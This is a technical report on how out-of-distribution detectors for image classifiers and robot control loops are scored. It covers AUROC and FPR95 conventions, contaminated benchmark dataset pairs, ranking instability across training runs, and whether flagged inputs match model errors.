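# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors: benchmarks, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

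## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means detecting, while a machine-learning model is running, that an input differs from the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A detector runs alongside the model, scores how unusual each input is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In a car, drone or surgical robot, the alarm can then stop the machine or call a person. Deep-learning research on OOD detection is about ten years old. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple score that later papers still compare against and the main metric they still report.

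An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an airplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Papers disagree about whether covariate shift counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, treats a blurry image of a dog as ID because the right answer is still "dog". Hodge and colleagues treat blurred cameras and unexpected fog as sources of OOD data. The definition therefore determines whether flagging a foggy frame counts as a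 correct detection or a false alarm.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_i)

A classifier's probabilities add up to one over the classes it was trained on, so a cat-and-dog classifier must divide all of its probability between cat and dog, whatever the picture shows. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), call this the closed set assumption, because the model works as if no other classes existed. Ordinary training doesn't correct a confident answer on an airplane because the training data contain no airplanes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an airplane picture may contain the features that separate cats from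 dogs. The classifier then reports "cat" with high probability, since training never required it to learn the features that distinguish airplanes from both.

The exponential makes this worse by turning modest gaps between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

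In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in a very common type of network, one made of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is scaled up by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the leading logit and the rest grows in proportion to α, so the top probability tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, given a mild condition on the network's weights. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but their technique can still produce high-confidence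 images within that limit.

### A score, a threshold and an action

A detector adds a second judgement, separate from the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues write it as a rule that flags the input x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise, where S is the OOD score and λ is the threshold. From here on, higher scores mean more unusual inputs, though some papers publish their scores with the opposite sign.

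The rule only raises an alarm, so the system also needs a fallback, such as stopping, resetting, landing, or handing over to a person or a simpler controller. Most of the detection literature covers only the score, but Hodge and colleagues want the response to monitor alerts worked out as part of deployment, including what the system does immediately and how engineers then assess and fix the problem.

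Scores fall into a few families, and each measures something slightly different from "did this come from another distribution?"

The cheapest scores reuse the classifier's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the highest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

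E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(f_i(x)/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −7, but the energies are about −10 and −3, so the second input counts as more unusual. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of ten kinds of object gave a top probability of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Both scores are still limited by what the classifier failed to learn, and both rise on familiar inputs that are ambiguous.

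Distance scores use the features, which are the numbers the network computes one layer before its logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the training features, relative to their normal spread. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the squared distance where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10. For classifiers, the usual version is the distance to the nearest class average. An alternative score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example. *CORE* (2026) describes how both go wrong when there are many features. Estimates of the spread become unreliable, and a few training points become near neighbours of almost every input, so an OOD input can appear close to the training data.

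Reconstruction and density scores don't need class labels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data alone, it should reconstruct normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, and the score is −log p(x). Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs well. Density scores can fail even when the model is perfect. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID values cluster around 0 and OOD values around 2, with equal spread. A perfect model of the ID density has no information about where OOD values lie, so it gives −2 and +2 the same score, although a value of −2 almost certainly comes from the ID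 group.

Detectors for robots and other machines that act over time can also use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The detector compares this prediction with what actually happens. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model only on normal runs of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables. They tried two scores, the prediction error and the model's estimate of its uncertainty. One detector in OOD-RL-Bench samples many possible next states and scores only the one closest to the actual state, so the score rises only when none of the samples is close. Detectors that use dynamics models can catch faults in which each reading looks normal but the sequence is wrong. They also tend to assume that the robot's control policy is uncertain where the prediction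 error is high, an assumption that *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) states explicitly.

### Counting the errors

A detector with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags an ID input, or a run that would have gone well. A miss occurs when it doesn't flag an OOD input, or a failing run. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, which equals one minus the miss rate.

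A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the unit being counted. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a whole successful run as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any moment, which is a much stricter test than counting single camera frames.

Ten inputs are enough to see how the usual metrics work. Suppose five ID inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five OOD inputs score 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The two groups overlap slightly, since one OOD input (5) scores below one ID input (6). Each choice of threshold gives an operating point, a pair made up of a false-alarm rate and a detection rate:

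| Flag scores from | False alarms | Misses | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 up | 0 | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| 7 up | 0 | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 6 up | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 up | 1 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 4 up | 2 | 0 | 40% | 100% |

Flagging scores of 7 or higher gives no false alarms and one miss, while flagging scores of 5 or higher gives one false alarm and no misses. No threshold avoids both errors, and the scores alone are not enough to decide which error is preferable.

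The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these operating points, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve is at 0.8 until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.2 and at 1 after that, so the area is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96.

AUROC also equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The five ID and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, with the ID input scoring 6 and the OOD input scoring 5. The AUROC is therefore again 24/25 = 0.96. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

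Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without first picking a threshold. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make bad individual errors. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, using the spread of its predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothing pictures scored as low as clear, easy digits.

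An AUROC also depends on the test, so the same detector can score very differently from one test to another. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. The best AUROC was 0.999 when they added noise to the sensor readings, but only 0.697 when they replaced each reading with an older one. The older readings were harder to detect because they were all normal states of the lander.

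FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. This definition doesn't specify whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as positive.

### What "false positive" means

In much of the image literature, ID inputs are the positive class. The detector accepts 95% of them, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that it wrongly accepts, which is a miss. Liu and colleagues use this convention. With false alarms on 5% of ID images, their energy score wrongly accepted an average of 33% of OOD images across six test sets (its FPR95), against 51% for softmax confidence. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts the same way, so the convention is still in use.

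In robotics and industrial monitoring, the positive is generally the abnormal event. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a positive is a run in which the robot fails, and a false positive is an alarm during a run that succeeds. An engineer used to this convention would take Liu and colleagues' 33% false positive rate to mean that a third of normal inputs set off the alarm, when 5% do at that threshold.

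In the ten-input example, both versions of FPR95 are 20%. Each class has only five inputs, so "at least 95%" means all five. A threshold that accepts every ID input misses one of the five OOD inputs, and a threshold that catches every OOD input raises a false alarm on one of the five ID inputs. If the ID score of 4 were changed to a second 6, the first version would stay at 20% but the second would double to 40%.

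Papers often don't state which version they report. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found some that never define the positive class. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID inputs as positive, but its version 1.5 treated OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is unaffected, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" are less ambiguous.

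### From a benchmark score to a safe control loop

Suppose an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores 0.99 on a benchmark, meaning that it gives a random OOD test input a higher score than a random in-distribution (ID) test input 99 times in 100. The detector is then placed in a control loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Concluding from the benchmark score that the loop is safe if it falls back when the detector fires requires seven further premises.

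1. The test data resemble the shift met in use. The lunar lander's 0.999 on sensor noise would be little comfort if the fault that actually occurs is a delay.
2. The unusual inputs are those the model gets wrong. Detectors score unfamiliarity, whereas the harm comes from errors.
3. A high AUROC implies a usable threshold, meaning one operating point at which both kinds of error are rare enough for the job.
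4. The threshold keeps its error rates after deployment. Ward and colleagues caution that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave can all upset a threshold set on earlier data.
5. Those rates mean a tolerable number of alarms. A small percentage of a very large number of inputs may still be a lot of stops.
6. Alarms come in time for the fallback to work.
7. Acting on them beats carrying on. Stopping, landing and handing over have dangers of their own, and after a false alarm the machine takes on those dangers for nothing.

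## The dataset pairs used as benchmarks

In most image research, the ID test inputs are held-out images from the dataset used to train the classifier, and the OOD inputs come from another public dataset. The first of the seven premises, that the test data resemble the shift that occurs in use, therefore depends on how well a few public datasets represent the inputs a deployed system will receive.

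### Where the pairs came from

Many tests use CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of object, or CIFAR-100, which has the same format and 100 classes, as the in-distribution dataset. The OOD images usually come from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), Textures (patterns such as stripes and honeycombs), Places365 (scenes) or Tiny ImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object). Researchers had built these datasets for other work, but they were public and already labelled, and their class names mostly didn't overlap with CIFAR's, so an experimenter could treat a whole dataset as OOD without looking at the images.

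Larger benchmarks use ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution dataset. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) traces the origins of the OOD datasets paired with it. Huang and Li assembled two of these in 2021 from classes they believed to be absent from ImageNet. One has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species from the iNaturalist project, and the other has 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of scene from Places. Textures is also paired with ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. To make the test hard, its makers kept images on which a standard classifier was highly confident.

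OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the pairs and sorts the partners into near-OOD and far-OOD:

| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution datasets by content. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, patterns and scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this rule, so Zhang and colleagues put the datasets on which existing detectors did poorly in the near group. One of these is SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet because the groups were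 defined by difficulty.

### How far scores vary from pair to pair

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector named FOLD and compares it with thirteen older ones on all these pairs. The table gives some of the paper's AUROCs, in percent, for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. Three of the detectors are new to this report. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie from the main directions of the training features. ASH deletes small feature values and simplifies the rest before scoring. FOLD measures how sharply the energy curves around an input's features.

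| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| Energy | 72.1 | 79.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.5 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 69.3 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 62.6 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 97.1 | 87.0 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 78.6 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 90.5 |
| ASH | 72.9 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 93.3 |
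| FOLD | 74.0 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

ASH has the best average in this comparison, but its score still ranges from 73 to 97 across datasets. Its false alarm rate varies even more. A threshold that catches 95% of iNaturalist images also flags 14% of ordinary ImageNet images, while one that catches 95% of SSB-hard images flags 74% of them. The Mahalanobis distance scores 90 on Textures but does slightly worse than guessing on SSB-hard.

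Changing the ID dataset reorders the detectors again. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ASH has the lowest average AUROC, 77%, while k-nearest neighbours scores between 90% and 94% on all six OOD datasets. With CIFAR-100, no detector scores above 88% on any OOD dataset. The highest AUROC that Park and colleagues report for any pair is 98.0%, so a reported score of 99% probably comes from a different test, a different kind of network, or both.

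A detector's score also depends heavily on the network. Park and colleagues' main tables use ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks of modest size. With a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 95% on NINCO in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that ASH loses much of its performance on transformers. A benchmark score therefore applies only to a particular combination of detector, network and dataset pair, and an engineer who changes the network has to measure again.

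### Known objects among the "unknown" images

A dataset can serve as OOD only if its images contain no objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by eye for eleven OOD datasets used with ImageNet-1K. They searched 400 random images from each dataset, including the backgrounds, for objects from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They left unclear images out of the count.

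ImageNet objects appeared in 59.5% of the Places images and 57.0% of those from Species, a large collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs. The share was 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures and 20.2% for ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O, at 4.9%, and the iNaturalist plants, at 2.5%, were nearly free of ImageNet objects.

In some cases a whole category coincided with an ImageNet class. Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which would belong to ImageNet's "mushroom" class. In other cases an object from an ImageNet class happened to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures or a plane in a photograph of the sky.

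These errors penalise the better classifier. One of the supposedly OOD photographs shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, so the benchmark counted a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, so the benchmark counted a correct detection. In another photograph, of a flying fox, the transformer correctly recognised oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted another miss. The ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to count as a correct detection.

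Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and remeasured FPR95, which is a miss rate in their paper. On Species, the transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on every dataset they cleaned, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained ImageNet objects. Before cleaning, 57% of the images in Species contained such objects. A perfect detector would rightly accept 95% of those, which would give it a measured miss rate of about 54%.

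This flaw made detectors look worse than they were, so an engineer who rejected one for its score on Places may have rejected a good detector. Other flaws make detectors look better. Zhang and colleagues dropped two older datasets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. They also found that the first version of OpenOOD let some methods train on example outliers from the same categories as the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

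The contamination still affects results because SSB-hard remains one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Suppose a detector ranks every truly OOD image above every ID image, but scores images that contain an ImageNet object just like ordinary ImageNet images. It would rank all pairs correctly for the 58.4% of SSB-hard that is clean and half of them for the other 41.6%, giving an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.208, or about 79%. A score in the low 70s is therefore less than 10 points below that ceiling.

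The same calculation for Textures gives a ceiling of 87%, or 90% for a version of the dataset from which other researchers removed four overlapping categories. ViM scores 98%, which is only possible if it gives high OOD scores to many of the pictures that show a known object. The most likely explanation is that ViM reacts to the look of a close-up pattern, which mostly coincides with being OOD in this dataset. The same tendency would cause false alarms in a machine that has to keep going when it sees a familiar object from very close.

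### A cleaner test and some very simple ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these problems. They inspected every image themselves and discarded any that contained, or might have contained, an ImageNet object. The dataset has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. Methods ranked differently on NINCO than on the contaminated datasets. For one transformer, ViM was the best of eleven methods on the contaminated datasets, but the Mahalanobis distance was the best on NINCO.

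That combination of transformer and Mahalanobis distance was the best detector in the study, with an average miss rate of 27.5% over the 64 classes, but its results varied widely by class. It missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which look much like the ImageNet class "sea lion", and 84% of the donuts, which the network tended to classify as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of input that matter to them.

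They also wrote what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. Each of the 17 tests consists of 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames or noise, which any detector ought to flag. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and a variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although these methods were among the best on natural photographs. With one pretrained convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, but it accepted under 3% of the images in a more general test of single-colour images.

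This is one of the more worrying benchmark results for a control loop, because a robot is more likely to receive a black frame from a dead or covered camera than an image of a fur seal. None of the standard photograph datasets would have revealed the fault.

### Rankings that change with the pair and the training run

The changes in the detectors' ranking in the tables above are typical. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested three well-known detectors, each published with evidence that it beat its predecessors, and one of their own. They used 16 ID/OOD pairs and trained all the classifiers in the same way. No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis distance came closest, beating softmax confidence on 14 pairs and ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, on 12. With a tenth of the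 training data, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only 3 pairs, probably because estimating the spread of the features takes a lot of data.

Two artificial examples with points on a plane show why better engineering won't produce a detector that is best on every dataset pair. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the training data and from the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier's confidence is very high. Every OOD point gets a higher softmax confidence than any ID point, so softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the class boundary, with a few stray training points beside them. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 100%, but the distance score has 32.5% because of the stray points. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly, so their accuracy can't be used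 to predict either failure.

Detector rankings can change even when the dataset pair stays the same. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.27 percentage points. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, however, the AUROC of k-nearest neighbours differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds, and its rank among seven methods ranged from first to last. A detector based on the largest logit had AUROCs from 70% to 89% across three public versions of "ResNet" with similar accuracy. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images changed the results by only about one point.

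Szyc and colleagues suggest that distance scores vary between training runs because they depend on where the training images sit in feature space, which changes with retraining. This space has about 2,000 dimensions, so 5,000 images per class leave it nearly empty. A classifier only has to get the boundaries between classes right, and retraining reproduces those well. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, scores based on logits were much steadier than distance scores. Published improvements are often small compared with this variation. On the eight tests in the 2022 version of OpenOOD, the best method led the second best by between 0.1 and 2.5 points.

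The noise is sometimes much smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet-18 three times with a fixed recipe, and the AUROC of k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Three runs are few, and averaging over several datasets smooths the result, but the difference is too big for these to explain fully. Some set-ups are probably stable and others aren't, and a reader can't tell from a single published score which kind produced it. Szyc and colleagues ask for several training runs, ranges instead of single numbers, and a full record of the training details.

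### Familiar objects under altered conditions

The standard pairs also use ID test images that look much like the training images. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) changed the ID test images in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat one class as ID and all the others as OOD, so a detector might have to accept airplanes and flag everything else. To build CIFAR-10-R, they added altered copies of the test images, which still count as ID. They used nineteen corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, each at five strengths, and five other alterations, including rotation and cropping. They built ImageNet-30-R in the same way from 30 ImageNet classes.

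The "generalizability score" is the AUROC on the extended test minus the AUROC on the original one. A score of zero means the alterations left the AUROC unchanged, and a negative score measures how much they lowered it.

All the detectors in the main experiment flag an image that lies far from its nearest training image, and differ only in the pretrained network that supplies the features. On the original CIFAR-10 test, a ResNet-50 scored 90.2% and a ResNet-152 scored 89.5%, too close to favor either. After rotations, crops and similar alterations, the ResNet-50 scored 83.6% and the ResNet-152 scored 68.4%, which gave the ResNet-152 a generalizability score of about −21. A large vision transformer fell from 99.3% on the original test to 93.9% with these alterations and 92.6% with corruptions.

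On ImageNet-30-R, however, the same transformer lost less than 0.1 points from its original 99.96%. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length brought the ResNet-152 back up from 68.4% to 90.9% on the altered CIFAR-10 images. In this experiment, the original scores didn't predict the scores on the altered images.

Some of these alarms are arguably not errors. In a separate trial, Khazaie and colleagues rotated airplanes by 90 degrees, and the AUROC of the CSI detector fell from 90% to 52%. CSI is trained to treat transformed copies of normal images as outliers, so flagging the rotated airplanes is consistent with its training. Whether this kind of covariate shift should raise an alarm depends on what the model does with the image.

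### Why no list of pairs covers "everything else"

Researchers can collect more ID data by recording the inputs a model normally receives, but OOD data includes everything else, and nobody can draw a random sample from that. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes for variety and difficulty because no procedure exists for sampling the concepts that might turn up in use. They also doubt that a single "true" distribution of OOD inputs always exists.

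The choice of pairs matters because AUROC is an average over OOD inputs. If a share w of the unusual inputs comes from dataset A and the rest from dataset B, then

AUROC = w · AUROC(A) + (1 − w) · AUROC(B)

Which detector scores higher can depend on the mix of unusual inputs. With the table's scores for SSB-hard and Textures, k-nearest neighbours beats softmax confidence by 79.8% to 77.3% when the two sources are mixed equally. If three quarters of the unusual inputs resemble SSB-hard and the rest resemble Textures, softmax confidence wins by 74.7% to 71.2%. Averaging over five benchmark datasets assumes that a fifth of the unusual inputs will resemble each dataset, and there is no reason to expect that in a warehouse or on a motorway.

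A detector can have any AUROC on a kind of OOD data that the benchmark leaves out, including the 0% in Tajwar and colleagues' first example. Adding more datasets reduces this problem only to the extent that they resemble the data the detector will receive in use. Training on outliers has the same limit. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a set of sample outliers. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, it reached an AUROC of 88% on the near-OOD sets, about seven points better than methods without such samples, because its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of those sets. On the far-OOD sets it scored 81%, below several methods trained without outliers.

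Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general OOD problem may be too broad and that researchers should look for narrower ones. That advice suits a control loop, because its designers know which sensors can fail and which conditions the training data left out, and they can collect or produce examples of those. A test built from these examples measures how well a detector recognizes events that can happen to the machine, though it doesn't cover surprises the designers didn't think of.

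### What fixed pairs are good for

Researchers need shared dataset pairs to compare methods. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern, with some papers still using datasets whose artefacts make detection trivial. When researchers choose their own pairs, they can, even unintentionally, settle on those that favour their method. With fixed pairs, fixed training recipes and public code, another laboratory can check a claimed improvement.

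A detector's results on one dataset pair also predict its results on others to some extent. Among the ImageNet-1K detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, those with higher far-OOD scores tended to have higher near-OOD scores too, although progress on the near-OOD sets has been slower. A method that does well on many dissimilar pairs is more promising than one that does well on a single pair.

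The tests also take little computing power. Many detectors need no retraining, so a laboratory can download a trained classifier and test it on all five datasets paired with ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues added a 200-class version of ImageNet for groups with less computing power. This makes the pairs useful for screening, where an engineer learns more from a failure than from a success. If a detector accepts all of 400 black images, the engineer can rule it out before paying for a week of recordings from the real machine.

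## Whether unusual inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

A fallback is supposed to keep a machine from acting on a wrong answer. Most benchmarks record only which dataset each image came from, not whether the classifier's answer was wrong. Using them to evaluate a fallback therefore depends on the second premise, that the unusual inputs are the ones the model gets wrong.

An engineer might want to know any of three things about an input: whether it came from another distribution, whether it shows an unknown class, and whether the model will err on it. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise dogs, but not deer, from pictures taken in dry weather. Whether an input should raise an alarm then depends on the question:

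| Input | Other distribution? | Unknown class? | Will the model err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in heavy rain, classified as a dog | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Dog in heavy rain, classified as a bicycle | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Deer | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Half-hidden dog on a dry day, hard to tell from a cat | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the guess is wrong |

The three columns agree only on the deer. Even there, "error" means a wrong label, which need not lead to a wrong action, since a car that brakes for dogs would also brake for a deer misclassified as a dog.

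A detector can flag every image of an unknown class and still miss most of the classifier's errors. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show unknown classes, and the classifier gets 24% of the others wrong, as a standard ResNet-50 does on ImageNet. It makes 2,476 errors in total, including all 100 unknown images, which it can't label correctly. A detector that flags exactly those 100 images has an AUROC of 100% for detecting unknown classes but catches only 4% of the errors. If the classifier were right on 99% of the images from known classes, the same detector would catch about half of the errors.

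### Separating new classes from a new look

Photographs from iNaturalist or Textures differ from ImageNet in both how they look and what they show, so a detector could score well on them because of either difference. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tries to remove the difference in look by taking its OOD images from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K.

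They then removed every class that falls under an ImageNet-1K class or contains one, as "frozen dessert" contains ice cream. They dropped all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently ("herbivore" isn't listed above "cattle"). Finally, they spent 20 hours picking classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out pairs like violin and viola, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no unknown animals, so testing on it can't show how detectors handle the deer.

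Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for six of the detectors. In the "new classes" columns, a detector should score ImageNet-OOD images above images of known classes, which are either ordinary photographs or sketches. In the "errors" columns, it should score all images the classifier gets wrong, including all those from new classes, above those the classifier gets right.

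| Detector | New classes, photographs | New classes, sketches | Errors, photographs | Errors, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 | 76.8 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 | 72.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 39.9 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 | 47.2 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 41.8 | 81.0 | 70.4 |

On ordinary photographs, no detector beat softmax confidence by more than one point at finding new classes. ASH had beaten it by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, where the images come from a different source. When the known images were sketches, every detector did worse than guessing. K-nearest neighbours scored 26.3%, which means it rated a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one about three times in four.

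Two smaller checks support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it rated the zoomed version more normal than only 62% of them. They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so every AUROC should be near 50%, but the detectors tended to flag blurry images and accept noisy ones. Some of their sensitivity to appearance therefore can't come from what a network learns in training.

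### Counting changed images as acceptable

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes full-spectrum testing, in which altered images of known classes count as ID. The OOD images stay the same, but the ID test set also includes ImageNet-C (corruptions such as fog and blur), ImageNet-R (changes of style) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set for the same classes).

Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most of the methods that Zhang and colleagues put through full-spectrum testing on ImageNet-1K. Softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts classes into groups before classifying, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports full-spectrum results, in which a version of ASH did best.

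Zhang and colleagues treat alarms on the altered images as mistakes, partly because a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. An alarm also usually stops the classifier from answering, which wastes its ability to cope with blur.

The second reason depends on the classifier getting the full-spectrum ID images right, but its accuracy on them was 54%, down from 76% on the ordinary ones. The test therefore requires detectors to accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a detector did exactly what a fallback needs, giving every wrong answer the same high score and every right answer the same low score. It would rank OOD images above the 54% of ID images that the classifier gets right and tie on the other 46%. Its AUROC would be 0.54 + 0.23, or 77%, on this test and 88% on the standard one.

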